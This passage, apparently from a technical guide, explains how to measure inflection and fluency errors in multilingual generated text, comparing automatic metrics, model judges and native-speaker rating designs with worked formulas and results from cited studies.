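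Burkert and colleagues may already have the material for such a count. Their round-trip test had all 82 configurations translate the same 100 English sentences into 29 languages, including Czech, Polish and Nepali, and they kept the translations. Linguists could mark the wrong endings in a sample of these to get an error rate for writing, which could then be compared with each model's score for detection.

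Until someone publishes such counts, testers have to make their own, and a small test can easily overstate a model's accuracy. If a model gets all 20 of the Russian inputs from the earlier example right, its true error rate on similar inputs could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it gets 100 out of 100 right, this upper limit falls to 3%, and with 300 out of 300 it falls to 1%.

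M-GATE's newest scores are from July 2026 and will soon be outdated. Nepali scores have tended to rise with successive releases, though models released at about the same time have scored very differently. The benchmark's public leaderboard adds new models as they appear, so it will show whether 0.36 is still the best score.

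## Scoring the output automatically

A native speaker of each language would have to count wrong endings by hand again for every new version of a system, so testers usually score most outputs with a program. Some programs compare the output with a reference text written by a person. Others check the output for the facts in the input, predict human ratings, or use a language model to judge the output. Several of these methods can score a sentence with a wrong ending higher than a correct sentence.

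### BLEU and chrF

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. A sequence of *n* words is an n-gram. For each length, the precision is

p_n = (n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so an output gains nothing by repeating a word. BLEU combines the precisions for lengths one to four:

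BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short outputs. It is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where *r* and *c* are the word counts of the reference and the output.

Suppose the reference is *Konferentsiya proydyot v Moskve* ("The conference will take place in Moscow"), and three systems write:

- A: *Konferentsiya proydyot v Moskva*, with the wrong case
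- B: *Konferentsiya sostoitsya v Moskve*, which is correct but uses another verb for "will take place"
- C: *Konferentsiya proydyot v Minske*, which is grammatical but names the wrong city

| | A: wrong case | B: correct synonym | C: wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Matching word pairs | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| BLEU, using only words and pairs | 71 | 50 | 71 |
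| chrF | 95.5 | 57.3 | 80.3 |

B, the only correct sentence, gets the lowest score because its synonym is in the middle and breaks two word pairs, while the wrong ending in A is on the last word and breaks only one. BLEU also doesn't distinguish A's grammatical error from C's factual one. The full formula would give all three sentences 0 because none shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so testers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating BLEU.

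chrF works in the same way with characters instead of words. For each length from one to six characters, it calculates precision (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output). It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β is usually set to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Written in Cyrillic without spaces, A and the reference each have 25 letters and differ only in the last one. They share 24 of 25 single letters, 23 of 24 pairs, and so on down to 19 of 20 sequences of six, so P and R are both 0.955. For B, P is 0.536 and R is 0.583, so its score is 5 × 0.536 × 0.583 / (4 × 0.536 + 0.583) = 0.573.

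*REBEAL* (2026) describes chrF as less sensitive to morphology than BLEU and well suited to morphologically rich languages, though still dependent on the reference's wording. The lower sensitivity helps when an output uses a different but legitimate form of a word, which BLEU would count as a complete mismatch, but it also means that chrF barely penalises a wrong ending. In this example, ten case errors lower a system's score about as much as one harmless synonym (10 × 4.5 points against 42.7). chrF++, which also counts single words and word pairs, puts the three sentences in the same order, with scores of 89, 57 and 78.

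If a second reference with *sostoitsya* were added, B would get full marks and A would still score 95.5. B would correctly rank above A, but by only 4.5 points. If a system wrote the wrong case in one of every ten such sentences, its average would fall by less than half a point.

Differences in spelling conventions can lower scores. Russians often write *е* for *ё*, so an output with *пройдет* doesn't fully match a reference with *пройдёт*, although both are acceptable. Some Devanagari letters also have two encodings that look identical on screen. Testers should convert such variants to one form before scoring.

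### Slot error rate and inflected values

Slot error rate ignores wording and checks the facts. A common formula is

slot error rate = (missing values + extra values) / slots in the input

For example, if the restaurant assistant writes 100 replies with four slots each, there are 400 slots. If six values are missing and two replies each add a value that isn't in the input, the rate is 8 ÷ 400 = 2%. Kale and Roy instead counted the outputs with at least one faulty value. If the eight errors are all in different replies, that method gives 8%, so rates from two papers may not be comparable.

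To find a value, the simplest checker searches the output for the text in the input field. In Russian this reverses the result:

| Output | Search for the lemma | Search for any form of the name | Search for the form needed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| v Moskve | missing | present | correct |
| v Moskva | present | present | wrong form |
| v Minske | missing | missing | missing |

A lemma search would count nearly every city as missing if a system inflected them all correctly, and would give a perfect score to a system that copied the names unchanged. The tester needs to search both for any form of the value, to check that the fact is present, and for the required form, to check the grammar. If 97 of 100 values are present and six of those have the wrong form, the slot error rate is 3% and the inflection error rate is 6 ÷ 97, or about 6%.

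Searching only for the beginning of a name, such as *Mosk-*, is simpler but also accepts *moskovskiy* ("of Moscow"), so "a Moscow restaurant" would count as a mention of the city even where the sentence gives a different location. Marathi chains suffixes together, so a list of complete forms would be very long. It is easier to store each name's oblique stem and accept the stem plus any suffix from a fixed list. For Pune, the checker would then accept *Punyat* ("in Pune") and report a suffix attached to the plain name as a wrong form.

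Some slots need other rules. The checker has to convert Devanagari digits before it compares phone numbers. A yes-or-no field such as "children allowed" has no value to search for, so the tester has to list the phrases that express it or have a person read the reply. The method also doesn't check the rest of the sentence. A reply with the masculine verb *proshyol* after the feminine noun for "conference" passes as long as the city is right.

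### BLEURT and COMET

Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict the scores people gave to earlier outputs. BLEURT takes the output and the reference together as input and returns a score. COMET also uses the source text. It turns all three texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a further layer predicts a human score from how the lists relate.

Learned metrics should handle output B better than BLEU does because they compare meaning. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested this in Indian languages by altering texts and scoring them again. Synonyms and paraphrases hardly changed COMET's scores. This doesn't show whether a wrong ending would lower them, since most readers would still understand *v Moskva* as "in Moscow".

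*Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026) compares automatic metrics with human ratings in Marathi and four other Indian languages. For each language, annotators had scored 1,400 translations from English out of 25 by marking errors. COMET's ranking of the translations was closer to the annotators' than that of the five other metrics tested, including BLEU, chrF and BLEURT. But its rank correlation with the annotators' scores was only 0.49 in Marathi, compared with 0.42 in Hindi and 0.65 in Malayalam, so COMET is only a rough guide to which of two Marathi translations is better.

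COMET scores from different languages are even harder to compare. Annotators found no errors in the Malayalam and Hindi translations of one English sentence about hydrogen ions, yet the Malayalam scored 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0. This pair is extreme, but the average scores also differ, from 72 in Hindi and Marathi to 86 in Gujarati.

To test whether script was the cause, Salvin and Hingmire converted the translations and references to Latin letters and kept the human scores. The average score gap between Hindi and Gujarati shrank from 14 points to 2. In Marathi, the correlation with annotators fell to 0.28, while the average automatic score rose by a point. The automatic score of one Marathi translation that annotators gave 0 out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7. Salvin and Hingmire attribute the problem to the tokenizer, which splits romanised words into more pieces, each less informative. The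 annotators never rated the romanised texts, and automatic conversion makes some spelling mistakes. But BLEU and chrF lost much less of their agreement with the same human scores, so bad spelling alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

Their remedy is to rank the scores within each language and script, then replace each score with the one at the same rank on a shared scale. This raised the correlation with annotators from 0.30 to 0.40 across all languages and both scripts. The method keeps the order of scores within each language, but it assumes that the translations are equally good in every language and would remove any real difference between languages. A tester therefore can't use it to find out whether a system writes worse Marathi than Hindi.

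Many languages are also missing from the ratings used to train these metrics. Neither COMET nor another learned metric, MetricX, had been tuned on Esperanto, so *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) recommends interpreting their scores with caution. Its main metric is chrF++, which agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did in earlier comparisons, especially for morphologically rich or low-resource languages. All the metrics in the study gave broadly similar rankings.

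### TaTA and the best language to train on

In an older study of African languages, the choice of metric did change the conclusion. Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022), in *TATA*, had models write sentences from tables in health surveys, in languages including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá. Fluent speakers judged whether each sentence was understandable and whether the table supported everything in it. These are the correlations between each metric and a rating that required both:

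| Metric | What it compares with the output | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | reference | 0.12 |
| chrF | reference | 0.16 |
| STATA | reference | 0.53 |
| STATA | input table | 0.66 |

Gehrmann and colleagues made the metric STATA by training a 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on some of their own human ratings, which gave it the advantage of learning from the same systems and the same kind of text. A version built on a much smaller mT5 reached only 0.21.

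chrF also made weak systems look respectable. With one training method, a large model scored 0.41 and a small one 0.34, although most of what the small models wrote was not understandable. STATA gave the two 0.57 and 0.07.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each language and tested it on the others. Hausa and Yorùbá looked strongest on an average of the common metrics, while Swahili was the best language to transfer from according to STATA. A team deciding where to collect more training data would have chosen differently depending on the metric. Swahili is the more credible answer, but raters scored only models trained on all the languages together, so nobody checked STATA on the models in this comparison.

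The raters also overlooked minor grammatical mistakes. The low correlations therefore show that chrF and BLEURT were poor at detecting nonsense and unsupported facts in these texts, and STATA's correlation of 0.66 doesn't show that it can detect wrong word endings.

### Romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, writing *aap kaise hain* for the Hindi "how are you?". Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, published in November, asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers this way in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They scored the answers with BGE-M3, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, by measuring how similar each answer was to the English original. Native speakers rated 72 of the answers on five criteria, for a total of up to 12 points:

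| Model | Similarity to the English, 0 to 1 | Native speakers, out of 12 | Grammar, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.790 | 10.73 | 1.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.786 | 9.30 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.686 | 8.91 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 4.48 | 0.89 |

Similarity scores and ratings rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models don't match. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have nearly the same similarity scores, yet their ratings differ by 1.43 points, while the ratings of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by only 0.39 points despite a large gap in similarity.

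The similarity score is worst at detecting complete failures. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English text unchanged instead of writing Telugu, and these copies scored a perfect 1.00, while its Telugu answers averaged 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Telugu script instead of Latin letters in 24 of 142 answers. Simple programs can catch both faults by checking for answers identical to the source and for non-Latin characters.

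Sharma and colleagues gave such failures a score of 0 instead of leaving them out. They write that leaving them out would have raised Gemini's Telugu average from 0.630 to about 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.794. But the published counts, 25 failures among 142 answers, give 0.630 × 142 ÷ 117, or about 0.76, which is still below GPT-5.5. Counting failures as zeros is sensible anyway, since users receive those answers too.

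The study is good evidence that a similarity score can reward a failed answer, but its ratings are much weaker evidence about which model writes better Hindi. Each language had a single rater, so it is unclear how much the differences reflect one person's taste. The 72 answers average 18 per model, and the researchers picked many of them because something had gone wrong. They also describe the gap between the two leading models as 357 times larger in the ratings than in the similarity scores, but the ratings use a 12-point scale, the similarity scores run from 0 to 1, and the two averages come from different sets of answers.

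### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads an output, usually along with the input and a list of criteria, and returns a score, a preference or a list of errors. It needs no reference text and can generate an explanation of its verdict, but it has to be proficient in the output's language.

Researchers often skip that check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers had no check, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages. The survey also cites Fu and Liu (2025), who tested how consistent judges were across 25 languages and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 (again, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

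More recent judges do better on overall quality. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for 2,000 model answers. GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. M-Prometheus, an open model trained as a multilingual judge, reached 0.34, 0.36 and 0.23. But people scored only the English answers, and the Spanish and Basque versions were machine translations. The Basque result is therefore evidence that GPT-5.2 can follow the content of a Basque answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise bad Basque.

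Native speakers did score the original texts in a study of Bashkir, an agglutinative Turkic language written in Cyrillic. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, had three speakers rate 100 generated texts from 1 to 5. The judges were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For grammar, the correlation between judges and speakers was 0.46. For correct use of Bashkir as a language, it was 0.16, which is not significantly different from zero. These are the average scores:

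| System that wrote the text | Grammar, judges | Grammar, speakers | Language, judges | Language, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

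For grammar, the judges ranked the systems in nearly the right order but scored them much too close together, putting YandexGPT only 0.06 points ahead of Mistral when the speakers put it 0.82 ahead. For language, the judges gave their highest score to GPT-2 base, which the speakers ranked second to last. Larger judges would probably do better. The correlation of 0.46 may overstate the judges' ability, because the texts range from nearly acceptable to hopeless, and those differences are easier to detect than differences between two good systems.

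Marking individual errors is a harder test for a judge. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers and two models looked for cultural and linguistic errors in long answers in English, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, and the speakers then confirmed or rejected each reported error. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it marked contained a confirmed error. The six best judges each found between 36% and 72% of the purely linguistic errors.

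These figures probably understate how well judges detect simple errors, because the researchers first had a model correct the grammar of every answer, which removed the easy cases. But they may favour judges from Google and OpenAI, because earlier models from those companies had helped to find the errors. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people, rather than models, had found.

Judges also report errors in correct text. At least two of five models wrongly reported an error in 35% of the correct sentences that Burkert and colleagues left out of M-GATE's scored set. Linguists had written these sentences to mislead models, so the rate for ordinary text should be lower. But even a modest rate of false alarms distorts the results when real errors are rare.

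Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge reports 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of correct ones. If 4% of a system's outputs are faulty, the judge will report 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 10% = 13.2% of them. The tester can correct for this:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (13.2 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 4%. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the true rate is 12%, the judge will flag 15.1% of outputs, and a tester who still assumes 10% will estimate an error rate of 6.4% instead of 4%.

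### Choosing a metric and checking that it works

No single score answers all of a tester's questions:

| Question | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output in the right language and script? | language and script detection, search for copied text | confuses closely related languages |
| Are the facts there? | slot error rate, with all forms of each value | misses facts without a fixed wording |
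| Are the names inflected correctly? | search for the required form | ignores the rest of the sentence |
| Do verbs and adjectives agree? | model judge that marks errors | missed errors and false alarms |
| Does the output mean the same as the reference? | COMET or BLEURT, within one language | may ignore endings |
| Has a new version of the same system changed much? | chrF++ | reacts more to wording than to grammar |
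| Does it sound natural? | native speakers | cost and time |

Before relying on a metric for grammar, a tester can insert known inflection errors and see whether the score falls. The test uses at least 100 outputs that native speakers have accepted. In one copy of each output, a program replaces the form of a name with another from a list of that name's forms, such as *Moskve* with *Moskva*. A speaker has to confirm that the result is wrong, because the same form can serve several cases and some names allow two forms. In a second copy, a speaker changes the wording but keeps the grammar correct, as with *sostoitsya*.

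The metric should score the damaged copy clearly lower than the original, and the reworded copy about the same as the original. In the Moscow example, chrF would pass a test that used only damaged copies, because it falls by 4.5 points for the wrong case, but it falls by 42.7 for the synonym. The most useful figure is how often the damaged copy scores below the reworded one. A metric that doesn't distinguish grammar from wording would get about half of these comparisons right, and chrF could easily do worse.

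To test a model judge, the tester should mix the originals with the damaged copies, show them to the judge one at a time, and count the errors it reports in each group. These counts give the detection rate and false alarm rate for the correction above. With 100 damaged copies, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If possible, the judge should come from a different company than the system under test, since models tend to overrate their own output.

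The tester should settle the judge's prompt before this count and use new examples for the count. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted its judge's prompt on 540 outputs, which could make the judge's agreement with people on those outputs look too high, and then checked the judge on 108 others. Some outputs were in Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany that none of the annotators spoke. They could check the facts in these outputs because they knew Czech and Slovak, but checking the word endings would have required an Upper Sorbian speaker.

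Inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones systems make, so the sample should also include wrong forms from actual outputs. The check has to be repeated in each language, since a judge that catches the error in Russian *v Moskva* may still accept a wrong stem in Marathi.

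## Collecting ratings from native speakers

A tester can trust an automatic score for Marathi only after comparing it with Marathi speakers' ratings. But raters overlook errors too, and some are stricter than others, so the design of a rating study affects its result.

### Separate questions for fluency and accuracy

Chuklin and colleagues had raters judge accuracy and fluency separately in French, Russian and Marathi. Writing "Minsk" instead of "Moscow" is an accuracy error, while putting the wrong ending on "Moscow" is a fluency error. For accuracy, raters saw the output next to the English sentence and marked it inaccurate if any information contradicted the English. For fluency, they rated how grammatical the output sounded, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each output, and the researchers averaged their answers.

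Fluent outputs with wrong or missing facts sometimes got full marks for accuracy. One English sentence confirmed a hotel booking for five people in Amsterdam, with two dates. A French output gave the dates but left out the city and the number of people, and all three raters marked it accurate. They also accepted a taxi booking in which the system had invented a "unisex" ride. Chuklin and colleagues think raters tolerate such errors when a sentence contains many facts. The instructions may have contributed, since a sentence that leaves out the city doesn't contradict the English.

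A better design has raters judge separately what the output adds and what it leaves out, as the WebNLG competition did. For the restaurant assistant, raters can check each slot in turn. Automatic scores can also help identify outputs to recheck, such as the "unisex" sentence, which BLEURT scored at only 0.18.

The order of the questions probably matters too. A rater who has just read the English knows what the Marathi is supposed to mean and may accept a stiff word-for-word translation. Collecting the fluency rating before showing the English is safer.

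### Instructions and training

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 81,014 ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. In a pilot, the researchers themselves struggled to agree on whether answers in five languages had a suitable tone for the local culture. They then revised the prompts and guidelines and described what each score meant. The share of rating pairs that differed by at most one point rose from 75% to 84%. It rose from 71% to 79% in Russian but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Because several things changed at once, the clearer guidelines may explain only part of the improvement.

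Their fluency scale covers vocabulary, structure and conciseness as well as grammar, so a rambling answer can lose points even if every ending is right. A test of inflection needs a narrower scale, such as this one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | no errors, and a native speaker might have written it |
| 4 | no errors, but the wording is unnatural |
| 3 | one wrong ending, preposition or agreement |
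| 2 | several such errors |
| 1 | hard to understand |

Without such definitions, one rater may take off one point for *v Moskva* and another three.

Candidate raters should first rate some outputs with known errors. Whitehouse and colleagues screened more than 1,000 people this way. Hidden checks during the work can catch raters who stop paying attention. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of some translations with random words, and raters scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases. Random words are easy to spot, so a test of inflection should also include hidden checks with wrong endings.

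### Finding raters for low-resource languages

Even a language with millions of speakers may have few raters available online. Dušek and Jurčíček could not use crowd platforms for their Czech data because hardly any Czech speakers worked on them.

For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found raters for ten Indian languages through Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. The raters worked on smartphones, choosing between two answers and recording a spoken reason for each choice. Each item took about five minutes and paid 10 rupees. The Marathi part had 2,172 items with three raters each, so it took about 540 hours and cost about 65,000 rupees (roughly $800) if each rater received the full rate.

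Dialect can affect the ratings. Standard Marathi developed from the speech of the Pune region, and people in eastern Maharashtra often grow up speaking Varhadi, which has some different forms. Varhadi speakers may accept a non-standard ending or find a standard one stiff. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises researchers to document which population their raters represent. Whitehouse and colleagues recruited raters for each variety from the region where people speak it.

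Speakers may also disagree about which form is standard. Some Russian speakers say *v Ukraine* for "in Ukraine" and others say *na Ukraine*, and the choice is often political. The instructions, like the answer key, should state whether both forms are acceptable. Users can also help decide what counts as an error. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes an Indian project on health chatbots in which community organisations and users help decide what to test and how to score it.

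In languages with little original text online, raters may have seen mostly translated apps and websites. They could see translated phrasing as normal for a machine and give it a 5. Mixing in some sentences that native speakers wrote without an English source can show whether this is happening. If raters don't prefer these sentences to literal translations, their scores are a poor measure of naturalness, though they may still be reliable for word endings.

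### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who mark nearly everything as accurate will agree most of the time even if they never read the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs:

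| | B: accurate | B: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: inaccurate | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of 100 outputs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.85. By chance, both would answer "accurate" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of cases and "inaccurate" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so expected agreement (p_e) is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

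Kappa also depends on how many outputs are accurate. If the raters again agree on 85 outputs, but judge 82 of them accurate and only 3 inaccurate, kappa falls to about 0.20. A low kappa for a very good system doesn't prove that the raters were careless, so a report should also give the raw agreement.

These are the kappas for Chuklin and colleagues' ratings:

| | French | Russian | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
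| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

By a common convention, the accuracy values count as substantial agreement, the French and Russian fluency values as moderate, and the Marathi fluency value as only fair. Part of the gap between accuracy and fluency comes from the scales. Cohen's original kappa, which the paper cites, treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, and the five options for fluency leave more room to disagree than the two for accuracy. High agreement on accuracy also doesn't mean the ratings were right, since all three raters failed to notice that the same facts were missing in the hotel booking.

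The low Marathi agreement on fluency may not be due to the language itself. Whitehouse and colleagues report agreement on fluency of 0.78 in Marathi, 0.75 in Russian and 0.76 in French. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which can give partial credit for near misses, so the values can't be compared directly with kappa. But Marathi doesn't rank last in their study, perhaps because of the screening and detailed guidelines.

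Those alphas may be too high. Across all languages, 18% of pairs of fluency ratings differed by at least two points, so the average squared difference was at least 0.18 × 2² = 0.72. With the reported standard deviation of 1.11, the usual formula for numerical ratings would give an alpha of at most 0.71, well below the published 0.82. The researchers may have used a different formula or left out some ratings.

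### Agreement between people and model judges

Watts and colleagues compared 30 models using about 90,000 human ratings. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language. Raters either chose the better of two answers or scored one answer for language, task quality and invented facts. GPT-4 did the same work as a model judge. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters:

| Task | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and GPT-4 |
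|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The second column makes GPT-4 look slightly better than it is, because the researchers compared it with the combined verdict of three people, which is more stable than one person's. When the researchers inspected some examples, they also found that GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes. Newer judges are better, but Whitehouse and colleagues still found that models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, unless the judge was trained on human ratings.

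In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about which of two answers was better, but its ranking of 12 models was similar to theirs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 (about 60 of the 66 pairs of models were in the same order). Disagreements about single answers partly cancel out over many comparisons. The wide range of quality also made ranking easier, as it did with the Bashkir texts.

Human raters have biases too. When both answers contained invented facts, raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases (GPT-4 did in 87%), and they favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. Most raters found choosing between two answers easier than scoring one. But choosing between answers doesn't show whether both contain a wrong ending, so a test of inflection also needs scores or marked errors.

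### Overall scores and error annotation

In error annotation, a rater marks each mistake and its type. Dušek and Jurčíček checked Czech outputs by hand this way, so they could distinguish names in the wrong form from sentences where no form of the name would fit. With only a fluency score, they would not have known which of the two problems to fix.

Machine translation researchers often use a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained experts mark each error, classify it and rate its severity. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that this can cost up to ten times as much per passage as an overall score. A common formula deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Grammar mistakes usually count as minor, so five wrong endings would lose no more points than one mistranslated word. A tester interested in inflection should therefore count errors in endings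 separately.

Kocmi and colleagues propose a method in which raters mark the errors and their severity but not their type, then give a score from 0 to 100. In English-to-German translation, it took about 30% less time than MQM and ranked systems about equally well. Bilingual speakers without MQM training could do it, which helps where experts are scarce. For slot values, a program can partly recover the error type. For example, if a rater marks the word *Moskva* and the input city is Moscow, the error is in the form of the name.

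Marking errors is partly subjective. When professional MQM annotators repeated the task after two months, only 29% of their marked errors overlapped with those from the first round. Low-resource languages often have just one annotator, and Thellmann and colleagues also used one linguist per language to mark translation errors. With only one annotator, researchers can't measure agreement between people. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that quality improved when a second annotator reviewed the first one's marks. But checking marks made by a program took only 2% to 12% less time than starting from scratch, so a review adds considerable time.

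An overall score is enough for choosing between two finished systems or checking whether users will find the text natural. Error annotation is worth the extra effort when developers want to know what to fix, or when the test is meant to estimate how often names get the wrong ending. Restaurant replies are short, so annotating them adds less work than annotating long translations.

### Using the same raters for every system

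On the main Russian test, Chuklin and colleagues used a different group of raters for the data-to-text model than for the other systems, and warn that the model's scores may not be directly comparable. More lenient raters could partly explain its apparent lead in fluency.

In the German study, two groups of raters used the same method on the same translations, but one marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and the other 1.00. The group that marked more errors also gave the higher average score, 84.5 against 81.8. A tester can correct for such a difference by having both groups rate the same 50 or 100 outputs, but avoiding it is better.

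Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used nearly 140,000 professional ratings of translations to simulate many rating studies and check how often a repeated study would rank the translation systems in the same order. Rankings were more stable when one rater judged every system's output for the same input, because a strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores alike. The researchers also recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work.

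On a fixed budget, they prefer collecting one rating per output for many outputs to collecting several per output for fewer. They used trained professional raters and caution that other kinds of ratings may need a different balance. A reasonable compromise for Marathi is to have three people rate each of the first 100 outputs, to measure agreement, and one person rate each of the rest.

### How many ratings a test needs

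Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe 80% as the usual minimum and found that typical human rating studies fall short of it for small differences. If each system has its own independent ratings, the number needed per system is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

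where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.04 = 392, or about 390 ratings per system. With the standard deviation of 1.11 that Whitehouse and colleagues found for fluency, it would be about 480.

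*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered only 100 texts. With 100 independent ratings per system, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 is about 29%. The observed difference has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, so any significant result will overstate a true difference of 0.2.

Rating the same inputs for both systems reduces the number. A sentence with a difficult name tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared effect. If *r* is the correlation between the two systems' ratings across inputs, the number of inputs is

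n = 392 × (1 − r)

| Correlation | Inputs needed, each rated for both systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 274 |
| 0.5 | 196 |
| 0.7 | 118 |

The correlation isn't known in advance, but a small pilot gives a rough estimate. Card and colleagues advise calculating the power for a range of plausible values.

Three ratings of the same output carry less information than three independent ratings, because they all depend on the quality of that output. If ratings of the same output correlate at 0.5, the 702 ratings of 234 Marathi outputs in Chuklin and colleagues' main test carry about as much information as 702 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 351 independent ratings.

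Comparing error rates also takes large samples. To distinguish a system that gets 5% of names wrong from one that gets 10% wrong, a tester needs about 430 outputs from each if the two systems are given different inputs. With only two or three raters, it may be more realistic to look for a 0.4-point difference in fluency, which takes about 98 independent ratings per system. *IndicTalk* (2026) had far fewer, with two or three graduate students rating 10 conversations per language and script. Marathi averaged 4.4 out of 5 in Devanagari and 3.75 in Latin letters, but with so few conversations, even a gap that large could be due to chance.

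## How the choice of languages changes the ranking of systems

Chuklin and colleagues ran the same four systems in French, Russian and Marathi, so their results show whether a tester who stopped after one language would have picked a different winner. A data-to-text model wrote each reply from the data fields. Plain templates copied names in unchanged, and corrected templates passed the same text through a grammar-correcting model. The fourth system was Google Translate, which translated a finished English reply. These are the average fluency ratings, from 1 to 5, for dialogue situations that also occurred in the training data:

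| System | French | Russian | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text model | 4.64 | 4.51 | 4.05 |
| Corrected templates | 4.48 | 4.21 | 4.29 |
| Plain templates | 4.31 | 3.95 | 4.32 |
| Machine translation | 4.19 | 3.37 | 3.73 |
| Human translators | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.50 |

The systems rank in the same order in French and Russian. In Marathi, the model drops to third, behind the plain templates, which never inflect names. The model's score is significantly lower than that of the plain templates (p < 0.01), but the 0.03-point difference between the two kinds of template is not statistically significant.

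### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau expresses the similarity of two rankings as a number between −1 and 1:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems form six pairs. All six pairs have the same order in French and Russian, so τ = (6 − 0) ÷ 6 = 1. Between French and Marathi, the three pairs that include machine translation keep their order because machine translation comes last in both languages. The other three pairs reverse, so τ = (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.

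With only four systems, tau changes in large steps. If the corrected templates had scored 0.04 higher in Marathi, they would have ranked above the plain ones and tau would have been 0.33. The perfect agreement between French and Russian could also be due to chance. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time.

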